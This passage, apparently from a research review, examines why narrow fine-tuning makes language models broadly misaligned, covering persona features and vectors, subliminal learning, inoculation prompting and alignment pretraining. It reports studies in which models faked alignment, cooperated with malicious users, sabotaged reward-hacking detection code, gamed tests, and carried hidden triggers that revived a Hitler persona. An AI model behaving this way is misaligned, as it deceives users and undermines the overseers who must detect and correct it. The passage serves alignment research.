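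Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on pre-training text. They ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose average activity rose most. They then steered the original model with each feature by adding the feature's direction to the model's activations. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. Subtracting the same directions from misaligned models' activations made those models less misaligned.

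Wang and colleagues called the most powerful of the ten features the "toxic persona" feature. It activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to take on a persona. Steering GPT-4o with it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. Among the models they examined, the rise in the feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Some reasoning models that they had rewarded for bad answers produced written reasoning that contained references to such a character, for example a "bad boy persona".

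Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. This suggests a third possible author besides a malicious or careless one, someone who is joking. Models trained on obviously wrong advice showed more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and gave more satirical or absurd answers, than models trained on subtly wrong advice. This helps explain why obvious errors didn't simply make models incompetent, since a cartoonishly wrong answer from someone who clearly knows better is good evidence of satire.

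The names of these features are the researchers' interpretations, and a "toxic persona" feature might only represent toxic language. But many of the ten features stay active over long stretches of a document instead of responding to particular words, which is what we would expect if they tracked who is speaking.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Misalignment training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the assistant's identity. Steering with single features produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination. This might be why models trained on insecure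 code talk like fictional villains rather than competent saboteurs.

### Persona vectors and the persona selection model

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a more direct method. Researchers choose a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, and prompt a model both to show it and to avoid it. The average difference in activations between the two sets of answers is the trait's persona vector. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the vector for evil made the models talk about unethical acts. Training on wrong answers to maths questions made them more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to making things up.

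Before training, the researchers also used these vectors to score real conversations by how much they expected each to strengthen a trait. They then trained models on the highest-scoring ones. This strengthened the trait more than training on random conversations did, even when another model had first removed conversations that openly showed the trait. Some of the high-scoring conversations looked harmless to people. A successful prediction like this is better evidence than an explanation found afterwards.

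In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) combine such findings into a general account. They credit the idea to earlier writing, including janus's work and *Conditioning Predictive Models*. On their account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

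They apply the inferred-author explanation to harmless data too. In one experiment they discuss, a model trained to use archaic names for birds then stated that the United States has 38 states. A writer who used those names probably lived in the nineteenth century, which would explain the outdated count. A direction for harmful answers or the loss of safety training would not easily explain this result, since the bird names are harmless and the number of states has nothing to do with safety.

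Marks and colleagues also report that when Tice and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of badly behaved AIs to pre-training data, the final assistants behaved worse, while descriptions of well-behaved AIs had the opposite effect. This supports the idea that pre-training sets the prior for the Assistant's character, but it doesn't show that different stories about AI would change how a model responds to insecure code.

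### Is the broad lesson simply easier to learn?

A model trained to give bad medical advice could learn to be harmful in general or only in medicine. Soligo, Turner and colleagues explain emergent misalignment by arguing that training tends to reach the general solution because it is simpler or more stable. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* summarises their work as finding that broad misalignment is an easier outcome than a failure confined to one area.

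The simplicity account overlaps with the author view. Suppose it takes 10 bits to specify a harmful adviser and 8 more to confine the harm to medicine. If each bit halves the prior probability, the general adviser starts out 256 times as likely as the medical one, and medical examples that fit both equally well leave those odds unchanged. A supporter of the author view would also favor the general adviser, on the grounds that people who deliberately give dangerous medical advice are seldom trustworthy about money.

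The two accounts differ on where the preference for the general solution comes from. If it depends on beliefs about authors, it should follow what the model learned about people in pre-training. If it depends on the network and the training method, it should change with the size of the training steps or the choice of trainable weights, even when the data stay the same. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the learning rate does matter, and *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* found that the choice of layers does too. Schreiber and Goldstein's models also learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned, which is some evidence against any claim that the general solution is easier to learn.

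Results from reinforcement learning give some support to both accounts. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, and it became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than a full answer written by a malicious author. Wang and colleagues concluded that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

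### A harmful direction without a character

A more direct challenge is that the change inside the model is to a direction in its activations, not to a character. On this account, harmful answers on all subjects depend partly on that one direction. Training on bad advice in one field strengthens it, so answers in other fields get worse too.

There is good evidence for a shared direction. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2025) subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found that misalignment in models that handle both images and text also depends on very few directions.

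But an evil answer and a kind one differ in content as well as in who seems to be speaking, so a vector computed from them may represent either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, by Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf, separates the two. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The answer was identical, so any difference in activations had to come from what the prompt implied about the speaker. The resulting directions from four unrelated fields overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, and about 82 per cent of what they shared lay outside the directions for writing style.

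Nadaf found these directions before doing any harmful training, then tested what happened without them.

| Change to training on bad advice | Misaligned answers in the comparison model | Misaligned answers after the change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Remove the persona directions from activations | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Remove random directions from activations | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Stop weight updates along the persona directions | 26.7% | 26.6% |

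Removing the persona directions while the trained model was answering eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The persona seems to matter more for how misalignment forms during training than for how the finished model produces it.

The intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, so the removal may have blocked all bad behaviour and not just its spread. Nadaf suggests that giving reckless advice in one field may already be part of the persona, which would explain the result, but didn't run the test that could show this.

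Nadaf also tested whether the same amount of bad advice has more effect when it covers several fields. It should if the model infers an author, because bad advice on code, medicine, finance and sport makes a saboteur who cares about only one of them less likely. Spreading the data across fields raised the log-probability of misaligned answers more than combining four separately trained changes did. The results were less clear when a judge scored full answers. Models trained on the four-field mixture gave misaligned answers 26.9 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 15.4 per cent for single fields, but the difference could be due to chance. Training on only code and finance raised the rate to 41.0 per cent.

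Experiments that keep the content the same provide the best evidence against a direction that responds only to harmful content. Insecure code had little effect on GPT-4o when users had asked for it so they could teach a class. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, bad advice affected Gemini when it appeared as the assistant's earlier answers but not when it appeared in documents. A shared direction could still produce the change in both cases, but it would have to depend on who was speaking or why, which would make it hard to distinguish from a persona.

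Nadaf's own results for the teaching data were weaker. The first training step on insecure code moved the model only about 7 per cent further towards misaligned answers than the first step on the same code with a teaching request. On a measure that adjusted for the size of the step, a step on ordinary, harmless chat scored higher than either. The models trained on teaching data gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for those trained on the original data. So in this smaller model, whether the intent behind the code was malicious or innocent made little difference to the effect of training.

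### A direct test with evil characters

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, compared the effects of character and error. They instructed a model to be evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, and had it answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on these answers, and trained other copies on Wang and colleagues' incorrect advice.

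The evil answers produced substantial misalignment, while the incorrect advice produced almost none. The incorrect advice also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the evil answers hardly affected them. Su and colleagues conclude that models learn a lasting disposition rather than merely generalising from false content.

The comparison doesn't settle the question, because answers written under an instruction to be evil probably contain more open malice than incorrect advice does, so a shared direction for harmful content would predict the same result. The near absence of misalignment after incorrect advice also conflicts with what Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o, though Su and colleagues used smaller models and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed clear intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A better test would match the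 two sets of answers for how much harm they would do and vary only what they reveal about the writer.

Another experiment, cited in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, makes it less plausible that fine-tuning simply switches the model to an evil persona. A prompt's distance from the centre of the training data, measured before training, predicted how harmful the model's response would be afterwards. Prompting a model to play an evil persona produced a different relationship between distance and harm. If fine-tuning just turned on that persona for every prompt, the two relationships should have matched.

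### Does bad data just undo safety training?

The remaining rival account explains the results without a new character. Giordani (2025) argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that training on insecure code erodes a model's earlier alignment training and lets the base model's behaviour return. Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the chat model, and the chat model after training on insecure code. All three were given the same harmful answer about wishing to kill people, and Giordani measured the probability each model assigned to every token. The base and insecure-code models gave the answer similar probabilities, while the chat model made it much less likely. After "I wish I could", the chat model strongly favoured words such as "help", while the other two spread their probability over a wider range of words, including "control" and "erase".

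Erosion of safety training probably isn't the whole explanation, because models without that training can also become broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. It started with a misalignment score of 7 per cent, mostly from a few narrow problems such as recommending suicide to vulnerable users. After training on bad advice, it became broadly misaligned to about the same degree as the ordinary version. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the versions of o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary ones.

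Results from base models also count against the erosion account. Betley and colleagues' base models became misaligned after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code, so the harmful answers weren't simply the base model's default. The pattern of refusals doesn't fit the account either. The insecure-code version of GPT-4o still refused most harmful requests, and the jailbroken version wasn't broadly misaligned. Domingues and colleagues treat weakened refusals and emergent misalignment as distinct failures.

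Giordani also compared training on insecure code with training on the same code after a teaching request, and found that the two often pushed the weights in unrelated or opposite directions. This fits the author view at least as well as erosion, because the two datasets differ only in apparent intent. But Giordani subtracted an average from the updates before comparing them, and if this was the average over both datasets, it could exaggerate the contrast. For example, updates of (10, 1) and (10, −1) point almost the same way, with a similarity of 0.98 on a scale from −1 to 1, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. Nadaf found a difference of about 7 per cent, which suggests that the two kinds of training have much more in common than Giordani's comparison implies.

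Erosion probably causes some bad behaviour. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on human-written data, it began giving incoherent, misaligned answers after only five to ten training steps. Harmless human data produced these answers almost as much as flawed data did, so they can't depend on the model inferring a malicious author. Wang and colleagues think this is probably a different effect from emergent misalignment.

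Harmless training also accounts for part of the damage to other personas. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, GPT-4o answered a questionnaire about morality as 100 different people. It chose the most extreme ratings 19 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, 48 per cent after training on secure code and 73 per cent after training on insecure code. Secure code therefore produced more than half the increase that insecure code did.

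### Traits that pass through random-looking numbers

Subliminal learning is the hardest case for the author view. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue lists of numbers. They trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes replied enthusiastically about cats, though the data never mentioned them.

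Cloud and colleagues explained this without any inference about authors. A simplified version of their argument starts with a student and a teacher that share the same weights, except that the teacher's differ by a small change t. This changes the teacher's outputs by approximately Jt, where J records how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step, of size η, towards the teacher's outputs, its weights change by

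s = η JᵀJt

To see whether the student moves towards the teacher, we multiply the two changes together:

t · s = η ‖Jt‖²

This can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or stays where it is, whatever the data are about. If t includes a fondness for cats, the student may pick that up too. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

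The original experiments found that traits passed only between models with the same base. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* gives a related reason for this.

According to this 2026 paper, a trait shifts the teacher's number choices in ways that are meaningless in themselves, and only a student with the same internal structures can connect the shift to the trait. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the effect. By contrast, a sign that people could recognise, such as frequent use of 666, would survive shuffling.

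Later work disputes that subliminal learning requires a shared starting point. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that traits could pass between base models that differed in starting weights, pre-training data, size or architecture. It also found the effect without LoRA, the small set of added weights that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* identifies as the cause. Shared weights may therefore make subliminal learning easier without being necessary.

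A defender of the author view could reply that the numbers contain evidence about their author that people can't see. Suppose a cat-loving version of the model is 0.1 per cent more likely than the ordinary one to write each list of numbers. After 10,000 lists, the odds of the cat-loving version have risen by a factor of about 22,000. To use this evidence, a student would need to predict what a cat-loving copy of itself would write, which would explain why a similar teacher works best. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding by Blank and colleagues that the teacher's instruction acts much like a steering vector and the student learns a vector that points in a similar direction, which fits this reply.

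Other results fit the inferred-author account less well. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher with one preference, such as a favourite colour, can strengthen a different preference in the student more than its own. An accurate inference about the teacher should mostly favour the teacher's actual trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that a student of an owl-loving teacher may have acquired only the concept of owls, not a love of them. It also mentions experiments in which students learned to predict the outputs of a random network, an ability unrelated to anyone's character.

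Training can therefore pass on traits by a route that may not involve an inferred author. This is a problem for the inferred-author explanation of Betley and colleagues' experiment with numbers from an "evil" model. It is less of a problem for the explanation of the bad-advice results, because those training data contain an obvious clue to the author's character.

### Does the selection follow Bayes' rule?

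Even if training selects a persona, it may not do so by weighing evidence. Wang and colleagues describe training as strengthening personas that make the training answers more probable, and this can happen without the model tracking probabilities for different authors.

Their attempt to reverse the damage is hard to reconcile with a simple Bayesian calculation. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 insecure programs, then on secure code, and about 120 secure examples removed almost all the misalignment. If a secure answer is as strong a sign of honesty as an insecure one is of malice, those 120 examples should cancel only 120 of the 6,000. Good health advice worked nearly as quickly, leaving 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned, though that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

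A Bayesian could assume that the author changes over time, or that recent examples count for much more than earlier ones. Either assumption would explain the quick recovery, but neither follows from the view that fine-tuning is conditioning. A simpler explanation is that a small change to the weights can strengthen or weaken a persona, and that the weights don't record how many examples produced it.

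The evidence for gradual updating is better within a single prompt. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measured how surprising text in another character's voice was to a model. Without a description of the character, the opening tokens were very surprising, but over several dozen tokens the surprise fell towards the level measured when the description was given from the start. This looks like inference about who is speaking, though the paper calls its Bayesian interpretation speculative.

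Prompts and training seem to act on the same representations. Marks and colleagues note that system prompts, examples and fine-tuning can all strengthen the same persona vectors, and they take this as support for viewing the effect of training as conditioning. This is good evidence for a common mechanism, but it doesn't show that the mechanism weighs evidence as Bayes' rule requires. Marks and colleagues themselves think that equating fine-tuning with conditioning goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

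### Could anything outside the Assistant have aims?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's character accounts for everything an AI assistant does. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant only while this suits its purposes. Emergent misalignment is consistent with both views, because an agent with its own aims could also use personas it learned in pre-training.

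They also describe an intermediate case, in which training adds a simple mechanism for choosing between personas. Suppose a model can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to answer as Alice in general but switch to Bob for questions about the Olympics. Neither character would be lying, but the system as a whole would deceive its users, and examining the Assistant's character wouldn't reveal the deception.

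Some behaviour already departs from pure prediction. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless maths problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's words, not answer as the Assistant. It gave 88 per cent probability to the coin landing on the side that led to the maths problem and 1 per cent to the other side. Over many versions of this test, its base model usually gave each side about 50 per cent, as a good predictor of a coin toss would.

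The result may arise because the network has acquired preferences of its own, because the Assistant's traits have spread to the other characters it portrays, or because the model now predicts stories in which events go the Assistant's way. Researchers have also found that a small share of internal features, under 1 per cent in one study, appear only after post-training. Many of these relate to behaviour such as refusals. These findings count against the strict claim that a fine-tuned model only predicts text from a conditioned version of its pre-training data, though they don't show that it has become an agent.

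Marks and colleagues didn't find their model any less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. But they think it could become less reliable as training grows, especially if developers train AIs for work unlike anything a human character would do, such as running hundreds of factories at once.

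## How do developers now try to control which character training selects?

Developers of chat products have mostly gone against the 2023 proposal's advice to have models predict humans, and they work hard on defining what kind of AI each assistant should be. If training does select a character, developers can influence the choice either by changing what the training examples imply about their writer or by changing the probability the model assigns to each character beforehand.

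### Why products portray an AI

Hubinger and colleagues knew their advice would be awkward for products, because a model predicting what a human would write will claim to be human. They thought this could confuse users, and pointed out that the proposed EU AI Act might ban AI systems from impersonating people without disclosing it.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that its workaround, predicting a human who pretends to be an AI, might make an assistant easier to jailbreak. It raises a worse problem in a footnote. If fine-tuning has turned the model into an agent, then training it to claim to be human means training it to lie about itself, which could make it much less aligned. The advice to portray a human is therefore safest if the RLHF conditioning hypothesis is true, and nobody has established that it is.

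Anthropic described a different approach, character training, in *Claude's Character* (2024). Its researchers listed the traits they wanted the model to have, such as making clear to users that they are talking to an AI. The model then wrote messages that would bring out each trait, produced several answers to each message and ranked the answers by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic trained the model on these rankings. This gives a predictor evidence about a whole character instead of one behaviour at a time, but a character who only pretends to have the traits would give the same answers.

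### Asking for the bad behaviour

Developers use inoculation prompting when training data teach something useful along with something harmful. Suppose the data are solutions to programming problems, and every solution is a cheat that returns the value the visible test expects. Developers keep the solutions unchanged but add a line to each training prompt asking for code that passes only the given test. They omit the line when they use the model.

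The cheating in each solution would normally suggest a programmer who games tests, but with the added line, an honest programmer who follows instructions would have written the same code. As with insecure code requested for a security class, the excuse has to be convincing, because one that only partly explains the cheating delays the inference that the author is bad but doesn't prevent it.

Some inoculation prompts describe a bad character instead of giving permission. If each prompt begins "You are a malicious, evil assistant", training can link the bad answers to that character without changing how the model represents the ordinary assistant.

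Two teams tested the technique independently and published papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, in October 2025. Tan and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-4.1. They first trained it on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model used Spanish about 60 per cent of the time, but when the team added that line to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French.

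The team then used the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The datasets contained insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The prompt greatly reduced broad misalignment on all three. Tan and colleagues suggest that models perceive malign intent even in the odd tastes, and that the prompt accounts for that intent. That would help explain a result that is otherwise difficult for the author view, though a prompt describing an eccentric but kind assistant would be a useful comparison.

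Other tests confirmed that the meaning of the prompt matters. A prompt about a model whose code often has subtle errors worked against the insecure code, but a very similar one that didn't mention errors failed. After the team taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, the prompt "You are Bob" worked about as well against Spanish as an explicit instruction did. The equivalent prompt for Alice, a character who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect.

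However, the inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the prompt. If training had linked all the training answers to an evil assistant, the ordinary assistant should have gone back to writing secure code. Tan and colleagues think the habit may have persisted because their prompt targeted broad misalignment rather than insecure code specifically.

### How much does a prompt leave to learn?

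Wichers and colleagues trained small open-weight models on four kinds of flawed data, which taught them to cheat on coding tests, rate restaurants by an irrelevant feature, agree with a user's mathematics, or write toxic replies to Reddit posts. With suitable inoculation prompts, the models learned less of the bad behaviour and kept most of the useful skill. In the coding experiment, two of the four prompts led Qwen-2-7B to write more correct solutions after training than before, even though every training solution was a cheat.

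They also offered a simple formula for the effect. Let B be how strongly the model shows a trait before training, D how strongly the training data show it, and E how strongly the untrained model shows it when given the inoculation prompt. After training, the model's level under an ordinary prompt is

B + k × (D − E)

Here k is the share of the change that carries over from the training prompt to ordinary prompts. Suppose a model scores 10 out of 100 for toxicity before training, and the training data scores 60. If the training prompt raises the model's score to 50, the model has 10 points left to learn. With k = 0.8, 8 of those points carry over, so the trained model scores 18 on ordinary prompts. If the training prompt raises the score to 60, the model has nothing left to learn and still scores 10 on ordinary prompts.

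The same formula explains when inoculation does damage. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on playful, brief answers with a prompt that asked for brevity, and the model learned to be playful but not brief. When they tried to teach empathy while inoculating against playfulness, the model learned neither. Asking for a playful answer had already made the model more empathetic before this training, so it had less empathy left to learn.

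The formula suggests choosing prompts by how strongly they bring out the bad behaviour before training. In four experiments, the correlation between this measure and a prompt's success ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The author view leads to a similar prediction, because misbehaviour is weak evidence of an assistant's character if the prompt would make an ordinary assistant misbehave. But the formula doesn't include an author, so the correlation doesn't show that the model infers one.

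Neither explanation fits the Qwen-2-7B results well. None of the prompts made the untrained model cheat, so the cheating should have remained just as surprising, yet inoculation worked. With Mixtral, including an example of a cheating solution in the prompt also worked well, even though it didn't make the untrained model cheat.

Safety training can make suitable prompts harder to find. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out bad medical advice or broader misalignment, possibly because the original model refused harmful requests. After trying ten rewordings, its researchers chose "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor." As an alternative to prompts, they propose adapters, which are small trained additions to the network.

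Wichers and colleagues found other drawbacks. In two of six models, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when a user asked it to. On clean Reddit data, it made the model worse at following instructions. Small changes in wording also mattered a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was much less effective. Developers also have to know which bad behaviour to expect before they can write a prompt for it.

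Preliminary results suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. Wichers and colleagues think training may override the model's first understanding of the prompt. Another possibility is that the prompt only partly explained the bad behaviour, so evidence of a bad author kept accumulating.

### What a prompt can bring back

An inoculated model may still portray the bad character when given a certain prompt, if it has learned that the character appears under that prompt. *Conditional misalignment* tested this with 90 answers that matched facts about Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the same unusual format as those answers. The researchers then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the prompt, seven of the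 ten called themselves Hitler at most 1 per cent of the time. With it, the nine models in which inoculation had worked did so close to 100 per cent of the time.

The author view can explain that result, but the models also often claimed to be Hitler when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". If training had led the models to treat the original prompt as an excuse, the opposite prompt shouldn't have had a similar effect. GPT-4.1 models inoculated against insecure code also gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant", while the original model did not.

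The choice of prompt made a large difference. Another inoculation prompt asked for the sort of answer a well-known twentieth-century person might give. It suppressed the Hitler persona in every run, and the persona returned only in response to prompts very similar to the inoculation prompt.

The model's internal response to a prompt may matter more than the prompt's wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared many prompts in two Qwen2.5 models. The prompts that brought back the suppressed behaviour most strongly produced internal states closest to those from training. Similarity between internal states predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording or meaning. The internal states could include an estimate of who is speaking, but the study covers only two behaviours and its evidence is correlational.

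Moving inoculation to an earlier stage doesn't remove the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used it in midtraining, a late stage of base-model training, and marked bad examples with a special "quarantine" token. The model's misalignment score was 0.21 under the default prompt but 0.51 when the prompt mentioned the token. Prompts about a sandbox or a simulation also raised the score, and even a negated version of the training prompt often had an effect.

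Some of inoculation's apparent benefit may come from the model tying everything it learned, good or bad, to the training prompt. *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* investigated this in seven setups. Varying the prompt's wording across examples increased the wanted trait under ordinary prompts, but it also increased the unwanted one.

A more selective method may reduce that tradeoff. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) kept the inoculation prompt on examples that mixed wanted and unwanted traits, but gave the other examples a neutral prompt. On average across six setups, models kept more of the wanted trait and showed less of the unwanted one than when every example had the inoculation prompt. Varying the neutral prompts reduced the unwanted trait further. But with a single neutral prompt, the unwanted trait increased in an experiment on poetic style, and the wanted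 trait weakened in one on harmful financial advice.

Adding good examples to the training data can hide misalignment in the same way. *Conditional misalignment* trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and helpful chats. When 20 per cent of the mix was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3 per cent when the prompt asked for answers in a coding format. Training on good chats after the insecure code worked better. After 10,000 of these chats, the rate with the coding format was 0.41 per cent, still about ten times the rate without the format.

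### Cheating in real training tasks

Reward hacking gives developers a practical reason to care about inoculation, since models can learn to cheat without anyone choosing bad examples for them. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a pre-trained model about ways to cheat, using either synthetic documents or prompts, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training that they knew could be exploited. One way to cheat was to end a test program early with a signal that everything had passed.

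The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour also changed in settings unrelated to passing tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. In one test, when asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model takes actions with tools. A developer who tested it only in chats would have missed the problem. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating.

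MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This is good evidence for the author view, because the model behaved much the same way in both versions, but breaking a rule suggests a different character from doing what the instructions allow. The result also extends inoculation to reinforcement learning, which neither of the October papers had tested.

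Misalignment may remain after inoculation. In Anthropic's training, unlike in most inoculation experiments, the model learns from its own answers and reasons in writing before it answers. *Conditional misalignment* examined both differences. To imitate the first, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on obviously false trivia answers it had written under an inoculation prompt. When they gave it that prompt again, 11.6 per cent of its answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on another model's false answers. Harmless or opposite versions of the prompt had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. Learning from its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

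These experiments used chosen examples, so we can't infer from them how often production models have hidden triggers. But they suggest that developers should test an inoculated model with prompts that resemble its training tasks, including prompts that forbid the behaviour.

### Changing the character a model expects

Developers can also try to make good AI characters more probable before fine-tuning begins. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added synthetic documents about AIs that behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training data and included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

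They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it questions that each had an aligned and a misaligned answer. In one question, the assistant had to decide whether its successor should serve its developers' goals or its own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned answer.

| Training data | Questions that matched topics in the added documents | Questions from other sources |
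|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories about good AIs had a much larger effect than removing stories about AI, so a developer who wants a safe assistant may gain more from adding good examples than from filtering out AI text, the option Hubinger and colleagues considered. Stories about bad AIs did comparatively little harm, and none on questions from other sources.

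The test was a simple choice between two answers. Random guessing would pick the misaligned one half the time, so it's unclear how much of the 45 per cent reflects a belief that AIs behave badly. The documents about good AIs also explained why the AI rejected the other option, so they may have taught the model which kind of answer people approve of, rather than changing its expectations about AI characters in general.

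The benefit persisted after further training. All four models received the same supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on text about good AIs chose the misaligned answer 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary web text.

After the fine-tuning, however, the model trained on the bad stories behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. Adding the bad stories later could produce a lasting increase in misalignment. Marks and colleagues' summary that such stories made the final assistants worse therefore holds only for some versions of the experiment.

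Developers can use the method without starting training from scratch. Adding good stories throughout training led to a final misalignment rate of 13.2 per cent without a special prompt, and adding them only in the last 1 per cent of base-model training led to 15.2 per cent. The method also lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

Better stories about AI did not protect models against emergent misalignment. One explanation is Bayesian. In the earlier invented example, each piece of insecure code multiplied the odds of malice over honesty by nine. If malice were ten times less likely at the start, about one more example would cancel the difference, and fine-tuning sets can contain thousands. A better prior should matter more when the training data leave the author's character ambiguous, as ordinary helpful answers do.

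Developers can combine a better prior with inoculation. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* applied inoculation to two models that had learned from stories about good AIs and to one that hadn't. It found no measurable interference between the two methods.

Good behaviour can spread from narrow training too. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) fine-tuned models with four constitutions, each a written set of principles representing a prominent ethical system. Training on examples from one narrow area of safety improved behaviour in many others. The models also came to endorse beliefs typical of the ethical system they had learned from.

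The four constitutions could rank differently on unfamiliar tests than they did when the training examples were closer to the tests. So the constitution that looks best on familiar questions may not be the best for situations its developers didn't foresee. Hubinger and colleagues described the same difficulty with a sincere AI and a pretender, but here all the candidate characters may mean well.

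### A predictor with no character to choose

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose to avoid choosing a character at all by building a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would answer questions with probabilities based on those theories. They distrust training a model to imitate people, because it may copy human aims such as self-preservation. They also distrust reinforcement learning that rewards results in the world, because it encourages a model to pursue goals and perhaps to manipulate whoever assigns the reward. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues hoped to use fine-tuning and RLHF to condition a predictor. The Scientist AI would instead be trained to match the probabilities that its theories imply. It would treat a sentence in its data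 as evidence that someone wrote it, then infer why they wrote it and whether it is true. This is an attempt to reach the latent knowledge that Hubinger and colleagues assumed nobody could get out of a predictor, but the 2025 paper describes a research plan, not a working system.
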